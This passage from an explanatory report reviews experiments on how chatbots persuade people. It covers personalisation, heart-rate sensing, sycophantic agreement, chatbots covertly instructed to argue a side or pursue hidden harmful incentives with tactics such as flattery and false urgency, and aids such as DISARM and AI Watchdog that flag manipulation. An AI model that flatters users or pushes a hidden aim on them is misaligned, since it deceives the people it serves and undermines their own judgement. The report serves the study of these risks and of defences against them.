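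It may also matter whether personalisation changes the arguments or only their presentation. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) kept the arguments the same. In their study, 407 people in Britain read about an invented flood-barrier project and the budget that experts recommended for its risks. An assistant then argued against the experts. For some participants, it explained its points using analogies from their work, studies or hobbies.

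When the assistant had a neutral tone, these analogies made it less persuasive. Confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than with the plain version. The analogies may have diluted the arguments or made people suspect an attempt to persuade them. They also made the replies longer and easier to read, and the separate effect of personalisation was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for these differences. Explaining flood barriers to a nurse in hospital terms may therefore achieve little, even if an argument about the hospital's own flood risk would interest her.

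According to Yazan and colleagues, an analysis of Lin and colleagues' first three experiments ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy, but all the chatbots in those experiments personalised their answers, so there was no proper comparison. When a fourth experiment included a group without personalisation, there was no significant difference between the groups.

Better profiles could still have a larger effect. Yazan and colleagues cite the psychologists Teeny and Matz, who argue that personality and moral values should be more useful to a persuader than demographic facts. An "unpersonalised" chatbot also reads what the user writes, so a nurse who mentions her job in her first message has already given it part of her profile. The 0.43-point gain therefore measures the effect of supplying a profile, not the total effect of adaptation.

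### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

Chatbots could also adapt to signals that users never chose to send. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against one of their opinions in replies of at most two sentences. In two of them, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

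In the first two conversations, participants did not know that the chatbot was reading their heart rate and pupil size in one of them. They rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had these signals and 2.33 when it did not. The researchers then told them that the chatbot would read the signals, and they had another conversation of each kind. The difference in ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was small enough to be due to chance.

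Disclosure had no clear effect on how far opinions moved. Across all four conversations, opinions shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when the chatbot had the signals. They moved in that direction in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without, excluding three in which the person started at the midpoint. The researchers found no significant evidence that this difference was smaller after disclosure, but with 24 participants, a reduction could easily have gone undetected. Disclosure also always came halfway through the session, so the lower ratings could partly reflect tiredness or familiarity.

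People may therefore find a chatbot less convincing after learning about its methods but still be influenced by it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, by contrast, disclosing a chatbot's aim halved its influence. Wei and colleagues' participants could already see that the chatbot was arguing against them, so they learned only about its method, which they could not observe in use. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

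The signals themselves may not have made the difference, because the chatbot received extra instructions along with them. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it did not, and this more assertive style could also have affected people. The replies were very short, as in the debates with GPT-4, and adaptation may matter most when a chatbot has little room to include many facts.

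### Preparing people for a flood of facts

Profiling contributes less to a chatbot's persuasiveness than its ability to produce dozens of claims, but fear of AI persuasion often centres on profiling. A lesson based on that fear would teach people to withhold personal details and switch off a chatbot's memory of past conversations. This would protect their privacy, but they would still face a chatbot that can produce dozens of claims, and might feel safer than they were.

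General familiarity with AI may not help much either. In the flood-barrier experiment, the assistant argued for rejecting the experts' budget, and people who rated their own AI literacy higher were more likely to reject it. This is only a correlation, and the budget had no right answer, but there is no sign here that their knowledge made them more resistant.

The evidence on how chatbots persuade suggests three habits that would fit the main cause better, but these are inferences. No known experiment has tested a course in them against a biased chatbot.

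People could learn to treat a long list of facts as a selection. Orchinik and Rand's successful warning mentioned one-sided selection, but a lesson could also let people practise spotting it. Students might receive ten facts against the city's driving charge and sort them by the argument they support. If seven concern the cost to drivers, the list contains fewer separate reasons than its length suggests. They could then ask which facts a supporter of the charge would have listed.

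Users could also check a few of the chatbot's claims, as long as they understand the limits of doing so. Suppose a user picks three claims at random and can always find out whether they are true. If 29.7% of the chatbot's claims are inaccurate, the chance of finding at least one false claim is 1 − 0.703³, or about 65%. With Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, whose claims were 95.7% accurate, the chance would be only about 12%. Three correct claims are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is accurate, and no evidence that it is balanced. Users would do better to check the claims that the conclusion depends on and to look in other sources for missing arguments.

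The third habit is to pause before changing one's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, instant replies gave people less chance to evaluate its claims and argue back. Limiting the length and pace of the replies reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, but the researchers changed both together, so the delay alone may not have helped. A user who pauses still has to deal with the full list of claims, and needs to use the time to think of objections.

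Waiting longer before a decision such as a vote or a donation could help. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion from a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so more than half of the chatbot's influence would have faded by then. But the effect of a good argument can fade too. Someone who waits would therefore do better to judge the reasons again than to trust whichever opinion is left.

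## Trust built up in conversation

Many people use the same chatbot for months. Suppose the tenant from the rent-control example has had a chatbot's help with a holiday plan, a quarrel with a sister and a complaint about a broken boiler. By the time the tenant asks how to vote on a rent-control proposal, the chatbot may seem more like a helpful acquaintance than a search engine.

Conversational trust is a user's belief, formed by talking with a chatbot, that it is capable and means well. Researchers often measure two parts of it: performance trust, the belief that the chatbot is dependable and capable, and moral trust, the belief that it is truthful and well-meaning. Both differ from perceived neutrality. The tenant may think that the chatbot leans left and still feel that it is on their side.

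### Where the trust comes from

People can come to trust a chatbot because it has been useful to them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had Americans use a new chatbot for four weeks before the field experiment described below. Participants used it to plan trips, check political claims and research economic data. Their average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

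People also trust a chatbot less when it performs badly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated the reliability of an assistant with a poor record at 2.5 out of 7 and that of a helpful one at 4.1, though they were less able to work out why the poor one was so often wrong. Judging a chatbot by its record makes sense when the user can see the results. The tenant can see whether the landlord fixed the boiler but can't check the advice on rent control in the same way.

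A human-like manner seems to matter less than one might expect. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm tone did not significantly change people's trust in the assistant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared warm, informal replies with neutral, machine-like ones. The style made at most a modest difference to trust and no detectable difference to people's judgements about the personal disputes discussed in the replies. Both experiments were short, so they provide little evidence about the effects of months of friendly conversation.

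Telling a chatbot private things, known as self-disclosure, is probably another source of trust. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had "serious conversations" with AI instead of with people. Someone who has confided in a chatbot may feel that it understands them. But none of these experiments varied how much people disclosed, so we can only guess at its effect on trust, whereas the evidence about sycophancy is much better.

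### Chatbots that agree with their users

Researchers measure sycophancy in several ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies of chatbots that agreed with false claims, endorsed users' behaviour in personal conflicts, supported their political views or failed to question how users framed a problem.

Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

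Reddit is a harsh standard because its users tend to be argumentative, as Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. In their fairer comparison, people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or without any discussion. The chatbot affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Chatbots therefore seem to agree with users more than human advisers do, although *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy in newer models.

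To test how this agreement affects users, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person a version of the model instructed to treat that person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Compared with people who talked with the disapproving version, those who talked with the agreeable one rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about 0.5 points less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, with performance trust 8% higher and moral trust 9% higher, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

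Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever chatbot they had used. Those who used the agreeable one seem not to have noticed that it was taking their side.

The gap in trust may partly reflect annoyance at criticism, because the other chatbot disapproved of the user. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, though the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

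In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Short conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts caused this change, while people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation.

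People therefore seem quicker to see bias in a chatbot that opposes them. In Maier and colleagues' study, people who felt their adviser agreed with them also found the adviser less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both chatbot and human advisers. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) compared chatbots with different political identities. Trust in AI was highest after people talked to a chatbot that shared their political side and agreed with them. It was lower when the chatbot shared their side but disagreed, or was from the other side but agreed. A biased chatbot can probably keep its users' trust most easily when its bias matches their own.

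But greater trust did not automatically give the chatbot more influence. Maier and colleagues' participants found it far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, but donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking with the chatbot, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 without advice. One reason may be that the chatbot was not instructed to push people either way. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It seems to have adapted to what people already wanted.

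### Everyday advice with a hidden aim

A chatbot with its own aim may behave differently. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday advice with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant picked a question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. Some chatbots had a hidden incentive that could harm the user, such as encouraging risky investments. Others had one meant to benefit people, and a control group used chatbots with none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

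Beliefs changed by about 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction and including the conversations without a hidden incentive. The median change, taking direction into account, was close to zero. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief are a better measure of the harm, and a harmful incentive roughly doubled them. If 40% of people would have moved that way anyway, doubling the odds would raise the share to 57%.

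Shen and colleagues then ran the conversations through several automated methods for detecting manipulative or deceptive language. Nearly all the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had changed. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14 with belief change. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which a chatbot with only a hidden objective influenced people almost as much as one that also had explicit psychological strategies. Lessons in spotting flattery, guilt or false urgency may therefore miss much of a chatbot's influence, as with Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots.

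The study avoided high-stakes topics and measured beliefs immediately after a single conversation. Participants had little time to form a relationship with the chatbot, so the results show how a chatbot with a hidden aim can affect beliefs before much trust has built up. The next section covers a related experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tested an interface that exposes such tactics during the conversation.

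### Would less trust protect people?

If trust makes people easier to influence, teaching them to trust chatbots less might protect them. Orchinik and Rand cite two studies in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by talking with it. *Just the Facts* (2026), on chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, also found that persuasion depended to some extent on trust in AI. But when the researchers asked 584 people who had changed their minds what had persuaded them, most mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned trustworthiness. People who had not changed their minds were more likely to mention trustworthiness, complaining that the AI lacked it.

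These are correlations. People who distrust AI may also be more stubborn, know more about the topic or put less effort into the conversation, and making someone else less trusting would not give them those traits. Some may also explain their lack of interest in an argument by saying they distrust its source.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to a test. They gave 801 people identical replies about a dispute and told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, by 0.56 points for performance and 1.09 for morality on a scale from 0 to 7. Yet the sycophantic replies affected their judgement of the dispute just as much, so lower trust gave them no detectable protection.

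Warnings can also work without much loss of trust, as Orchinik and Rand's did. The strong partisan warning that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested lowered people's ratings of how persuasive the chatbot had been by 0.31 standard deviations, about three times as much as it lowered their general trust in AI chatbots.

The kind of trust may matter too. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, emotional trust in the assistant and trust in its competence predicted changes in people's confidence in the experts, but in opposite directions. People with more AI literacy had less trust in the assistant's competence, but their confidence in the experts changed no differently from other people's. A course could therefore make people more sceptical of AI without making them harder to persuade.

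### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that people had used for weeks, which none of the experiments above did. Their participants were registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot with web search, voice conversations and other familiar features, and let people bring over their preferences from the AI they already used. After four introductory weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups.

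For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their initial view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The instruction told the model to add one or two sentences about the policy, at most once per conversation and only when there was a natural opening. The other 1,738 people used the chatbot without this instruction. During the final survey, 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot, while everyone else discussed an unrelated topic.

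The researchers measured attitudes with three questions, each on a five-point scale. One question was about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, and the researchers also calculated how many people would have changed sides if that question had been a vote.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
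| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in the imagined vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in "trying to persuade me" ratings, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Increase in "biased" ratings, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from about 0 to 0.069 standard deviations. The plausible range for the imagined vote ran from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.7. Weekly surveys detected no effect at any point during the eight weeks, and no clear sign that one was building.

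### Why the covert argument did so little

People rarely raised subjects that gave the chatbot a chance to mention basic income. Velez and colleagues had chosen it because it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, but economic problems came up in only 1.8% of conversations. Other political topics were rarer, with immigration at 0.3% and abortion at 0.04%. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to everyone's version of the chatbot, but by the end only 60% of the group had seen a mention.

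The chatbot also mentioned basic income in only about 11% of the conversations that seemed to offer an opening for it, and in 3.4% of all conversations.

Low exposure only partly explains why the hidden instruction had so little effect. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those additional people, dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect on them of about 0.07, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings for the chatbot's arguments heard more than twice as many arguments as people whose chats suggested few, but their attitudes moved no further.

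The arguments were probably too slight. Sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This fits the evidence that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many facts. The effect may also have faded quickly. Among people who had discussed a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though these people were not a random group.

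A company could make its chatbot argue more often or at greater length, but users might notice. Users rated even this restrained version slightly more biased than the ordinary one, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage covert persuasion. But the cost was small, and people sent about as many messages as the control group during the experiment.

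They also trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did. The difference was 0.026 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. These users could think a chatbot somewhat biased without trusting it any less, so lessons on neutrality and lessons on trust need different content.

### A trusted adviser and a live question

The experiment is good evidence against the fear that small nudges in unrelated conversations add up to a large change of opinion. It is weaker evidence on whether trust makes a chatbot more persuasive. The covert effect was larger among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The open conversation was with an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey, so the experiment did not test how far the same argument would have moved people if it had come from the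 assistant they had used for three months.

A smaller test during the introductory weeks is closer to the tenant's situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed either to emphasize social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The favourable version shifted attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more in favour of social media than the balanced one did, about five times the covert effect on basic income. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and they chose the topic rather than leaving it to participants. But the result suggests that a hidden slant has much more influence when the conversation is already about the subject.

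Such conversations are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, examined American conversations from the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But a voter needs to ask only once, and if they ask shortly before voting, an effect that fades within weeks could still last until election day.

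Training should therefore focus on moments when people ask for advice on a decision, rather than teach them to be on guard in every chat, including ones about recipes. It should also address two mistakes that trust encourages.

One is to treat agreement as evidence. How much an adviser's agreement should count depends on how often the adviser would have agreed anyway:

odds of being right after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if right ÷ chance of agreement if wrong).

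Suppose the tenant is 50% sure of an opinion. A frank friend agrees with 90% of the tenant's correct opinions and 30% of the mistaken ones, so the friend's agreement multiplies the odds by 3 and should make the tenant 75% sure. A chatbot agrees with 90% of the correct opinions and 80% of the mistaken ones, so its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.125 and should make the tenant about 53% sure.

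*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how a chatbot's agreement can keep people from finding the truth. Participants tried to discover the rule behind number sequences, which was that the numbers were even. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who got examples from an ordinary GPT chatbot. The ordinary chatbot behaved like one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Even true examples could mislead people by giving them no reason to doubt their first idea.

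The other mistake is to treat warmth or helpfulness as a sign of whose aims the system serves. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the covert version differed from the ordinary one only by one added instruction. It could plan a trip just as well, so its help with that task would not have revealed the instruction. A teacher could show students two friendly assistants that give equally good help with a letter, then reveal that one was instructed to oppose rent control.

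Cheng and colleagues suggest teaching people about sycophancy through lessons modelled on inoculation, but did not test any. Knowledge alone may not be enough. In the guessing-game experiment Requarth describes, even people who knew the computer's praise was meaningless rated the computer as more competent. Practice might work better than explanation. The tenant could describe the quarrel from the sister's point of view in a new conversation and see whether the chatbot supports her as well, which would mean its support for the tenant was little evidence that the tenant was right.

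## Lessons about language models and help during the conversation

Researchers have tested three kinds of help that go further than a one-paragraph warning. Before a conversation, people can take lessons on how developers build language models, which require them to understand the system, or practice debating a chatbot, which requires them to find and defend arguments. During a conversation, live aids monitor the exchange and alert the user when the chatbot seems manipulative, so the user usually only has to read the alert.

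People can use what they learn from a lesson or a practice debate with any chatbot, for as long as they remember it. A live aid works only where someone has installed it. It may help its users resist a biased chatbot but leave them no better prepared to do so without it.

### Playing the part of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, an interactive lesson of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model going through training. In pre-training, they predict how a text continues. Post-training is divided into supervised fine-tuning, where they answer questions by imitating example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they pick the better of two acceptable answers. After each choice, a score shows whether they have improved as a model, and a short note explains a concept such as hallucination, the tendency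 of models to make things up.

The researchers recruited American adults online in December 2025 and randomly assigned them to the lesson or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three persuasive chatbots, all instructed to tailor their messages to the person's demographic details. One chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means and for no specific cause, much as a fraudster might. The third helped people choose one of five New York hotels and gave priority to hotels it presented as "Featured". Participants knew they would not lose real money, but the researchers asked them to act as if they could.

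| Chatbot | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money without a specific cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjusting for the type of chatbot and for people's background, Fan and colleagues found that the lesson reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, an odds ratio of 0.58 (p = .045). Odds are the share of people persuaded divided by the share not persuaded, so a 42% drop in the odds doesn't mean that 42% fewer people were persuaded. In the video group, 59.4% of people were persuaded and 40.6% were not, which gives odds of about 1.46. Multiplying by 0.58 lowers the odds to 0.85, which corresponds to about 46% of people persuaded (0.85 ÷ 1.85). The share persuaded would fall by about 13 percentage points, less than a quarter of the original share. With a chatbot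 that persuaded only 10% of people, the same odds ratio would lower the share to about 6%.

The lesson group did slightly better in all three situations, but the evidence is weak. The odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.99, so the lesson could have reduced the odds by two-thirds or by almost nothing. None of the three differences was statistically significant on its own. Without the adjustments, the overall difference is 11 points, with a margin of error of about 12. Of the 469 people who started the study, 274 were in the final analysis. Some of the others failed an attention check before the lesson, but if different kinds of people dropped out of the lesson than out of the video, the two groups were no longer fully comparable.

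This experiment had no group that talked with a neutral chatbot. Some people would have donated or chosen the featured hotel anyway, and without that group, nobody can tell how many. Readers therefore can't calculate the percentage by which LLMimic reduced persuasion, or compare 15 minutes of LLMimic with the four-sentence warning that Orchinik and Rand tested to see which protects people better.

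### What made the lesson work

The lesson raised people's average rating of their own AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70. Fan and colleagues used a mediation analysis to check whether this explained the drop in persuasion. This kind of analysis multiplies the lesson's estimated effect on a measured trait by how strongly that trait predicts the outcome. The lesson clearly raised self-rated literacy (a standardized effect of 0.27), but literacy hardly predicted whether people gave in (−0.04, which could easily be due to chance). The lesson's effect through literacy was therefore about −0.01, which is practically zero. Trust in AI did not explain the result either, because it fell by similar amounts in both groups.

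Among the individual questions, the largest gain was on the statement "I can explain how AI is trained", which averaged 5.5 out of 7 after the lesson and 4.4 after the video. The groups did not differ significantly on whether they said they notice AI influencing their decisions or can prevent it. The lesson group therefore resisted more without feeling better able to resist, which is another reason not to judge a course by how capable people feel at the end of it. This does not show that knowledge of AI is useless, because people rated their own knowledge and a proper test might have measured it better.

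The lesson taught players about persuasion as well as how developers train models. The pre-training stage included examples of manipulative language and gender stereotypes. In the next stage, players produced persuasive messages about losing weight, using appeals to logic and credibility. In the last stage, they saw how models use emotion and personal details to persuade. LLMimic resembles the inoculation game Bad News in teaching these tactics. The benefit could have come from understanding the training process, from practising the tactics, or from a reminder that chatbots can persuade.

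A reminder alone is perhaps the least likely explanation, because the video group also had one, though it was weaker. Before using the persuasive chatbot, both groups took the same short quiz, which included a question describing ways language models persuade people.

Researchers could separate the explanations by randomly assigning people to a lesson on training, a lesson on persuasion tactics, both or neither. This would need a far larger study. If one part alone had half the effect of the whole lesson, each group would need more than 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

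In the hotel scenario, people who had taken the lesson talked with the chatbot for longer, 9.5 minutes on average compared with 7.0, and rated it as more persuasive and more truthful. Yet fewer of them chose the hotel it promoted. This suggests that the lesson did not simply make people hostile to the chatbot. They may have recognized a sales pitch, found the information useful and decided for themselves.

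### Practice debates with a chatbot

People could also practice arguing with a chatbot. The resident who defended a driving charge in an earlier example had a prepared answer to one argument, but not to the arguments that the chatbot raised next. Because a chatbot can respond to each answer, practicing with one might prepare people for such follow-up arguments better than an essay would.

In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a partner as part of a system called MindFort. Their chatbot first argued for common misconceptions, such as that brushing teeth every day harms the enamel. It then asked the user to disprove them. When users asked for sources, it usually encouraged them to search for evidence themselves.

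The 61 participants each took four short lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. They debated with the chatbot in one lesson, read an essay supporting the true belief in another, wrote their own rebuttals in a third, and had no preparation in the remaining one. Immediately afterwards, they read a convincing but misleading essay attacking the belief. The researchers measured certainty on the same 15-point scale that McGuire used.

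After the attack, certainty fell by an average of 2.18 points without preparation, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after the debate. However, in a model that accounted for differences between people and between topics, the debate reduced the fall by only 0.32 points, which could easily be due to chance. None of the three methods was significantly better than no preparation.

Szabó and colleagues also removed outlying scores, which may have excluded some of the people the misleading essay affected most. The pattern was different over the whole lesson, from the first rating to the last. Certainty fell by 1.35 points with the debate and by only 0.54 with the supportive essay, though this difference was not significant either. The experiment shows that such practice is feasible, but it is not good evidence that the practice protects people.

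The chatbot also had two conflicting jobs, threatening the user's belief and helping the user defend it. One participant complained that it "seemed to change its position". The researchers suggest giving the two jobs to separate chatbots. This would suit training against biased chatbots, because a real one may never give in to the user.

### Inoculation by a chatbot and against a chatbot

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that a chatbot can deliver an inoculation in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. They surveyed 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. About 90% talked with a chatbot and the rest read an article. In the prebunking group, the chatbot or article explained why certain rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls were false. In the placebo group, it covered an unrelated subject,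 such as making a plan to vote.

The chatbot followed a script in which it introduced each rumour, gave the facts against it, asked for the person's reaction and answered questions before moving on. Everyone then read two real news articles that spread the rumours, such as the claim that thousands of non-citizens had voted in Nevada.

On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumours rose by about 0.19 points in the placebo group after people read the articles and fell by about 0.13 in the prebunking group, an estimated benefit of 0.32 points. When 4,385 of the voters answered a second survey after the election, one to three weeks later, the benefit was still 0.20 points. Both effects are small but statistically clear. Articles worked about as well as the chatbot, but so few people read them that the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

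The prebunking also lowered belief in rumours on the topic it had not addressed, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 in the second survey. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance. But participants had read no misleading articles on that topic, so they had no attack to resist. The general facts about election security that the researchers gave the chatbot may have made all the rumours seem less likely.

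In both projects, a chatbot taught the inoculation, and the later attack was a fixed text that could not answer people's objections. The results therefore show that a chatbot can deliver inoculation, but neither experiment tested whether inoculation protects people against a chatbot.

A direct test would need only a small change to these designs. After the practice debate or the prebunking, half the participants could talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for the misconception, while the other half read the same arguments in an essay. If the preparation protected people from the essay but not from the chatbot, the chatbot's ability to reply would be the likely reason.

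### A live aid that names tactics and aims

Live aids don't depend on predicting the attack, because they respond to what the chatbot has just written. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* introduced one such aid, DISARM, and tested it with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot, adapted from the one in Shen and colleagues' study of everyday advice, always had a hidden incentive that could harm the user. It ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and could use 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

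Each participant sent the chatbot seven to ten messages. After its third reply, about half saw a notice explaining that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifying the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary in the style of a nutrition label covered the whole conversation.

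Interviews with 12 people had shaped this design. An earlier version showed a detailed, constantly updated list of tactics beside the chat, but people found it overwhelming and rarely used it. They preferred short tags that they could open when they wanted to know more.

People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful position on a 100-point scale without the aid and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. This percentage may be too low, as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. The software offered people the topics on which their initial belief and confidence were lowest, so some ratings would probably have risen without any persuasion.

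A notice partway through a conversation may also come early enough to help. Earlier experiments raised the possibility that people who recognize persuasion near the end have already accepted too many arguments. Here the first notice came only after three replies, and it still made a large difference.

The aid changed people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions more than their plans to act on its advice. Trust fell from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7, an effect of more than 0.8 standard deviations. The effect on plans to act was about 0.5 standard deviations.

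### How DISARM knew what the chatbot was doing

The 78% figure depends on access to the chatbot's plans. Before writing each reply, the chatbot had to plan which tactic and incentive, if any, it would use, and DISARM took its labels directly from this plan. Outside an experiment, an aid could rarely see a manipulative chatbot's plans, and a company with a hidden aim would have no reason to provide them.

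The researchers tried to identify the tactics and incentives from the text alone, but gave up on this approach. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Their kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49, which is only moderate. A language model given the same task had a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11 when compared with the human labels, barely better than chance.

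The result therefore shows how much accurate disclosure could help, not how well a real product would work. The experiment also resembles one by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which revealing a chatbot's aim and instructions halved its influence. DISARM also revealed the chatbot's aim, along with the tactics, the highlighted phrases and the running summary. Because the researchers tested all these features together, the DISARM experiment cannot show whether naming the tactics added anything to naming the aim.

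### What people wrote back

The researchers also sorted all 1,927 messages from the people who had DISARM into 16 kinds of response, in five broad groups. A message could belong to more than one.

| What the user did | Examples | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Continued without resisting | Cooperating, giving a brief answer | 40.5% |
| Argued against the content | Questioning the logic, giving a counterexample, asking for proof | 28.4% |
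| Tried to redirect the chatbot | Asking for another view, demanding specifics, refusing a suggestion | 24.0% |
| Expressed a feeling | Disbelief, discomfort, hostility | 7.0% |
| Challenged its motives | Asking whether it was manipulating them, ordering it to stop | 4.6% |

People disputed the content of the chatbot's messages roughly six times as often as they questioned its motives, even though the aid had told them about those motives. Those who more often continued without resisting shifted further towards the harmful position (correlation 0.28). Disputing the content was associated with a smaller shift, but questioning the chatbot's motives had no clear relationship with the direction of the shift.

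It is too early to conclude from this that people should argue more. Someone who already disagrees with a chatbot is more likely to argue and less likely to change their mind, whether or not arguing helps. The researchers also analysed only the group with the aid, and included some messages people wrote before the first notice. The figures describe what people do with such an aid, but don't show that it made them push back more.

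### Warnings before or during the conversation

In one experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared help given before a conversation with help given during it. Their aid, AI Watchdog, appears as an animated dog beside the chat window and barks when its software detects a manipulative reply. Unlike DISARM, AI Watchdog assesses the conversation from its text.

The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation on social media with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. At ten fixed points, the chatbot had instructions to manipulate them in one of five ways:

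- It flattered the user before making a suggestion.
- It described one product or place warmly and its rival in one plain sentence.
- It claimed human experiences, such as remembering the smell of bread.
- It slipped in a topic the user had not raised, as if it followed naturally.
- It encouraged something harmful, such as putting clients' names in a presentation.

After each of these replies, people chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups of 30.

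| Help | When it came | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five tactics | Before | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example of a tactic | Before | 59.3% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | During | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written reply | During | 63.0% |

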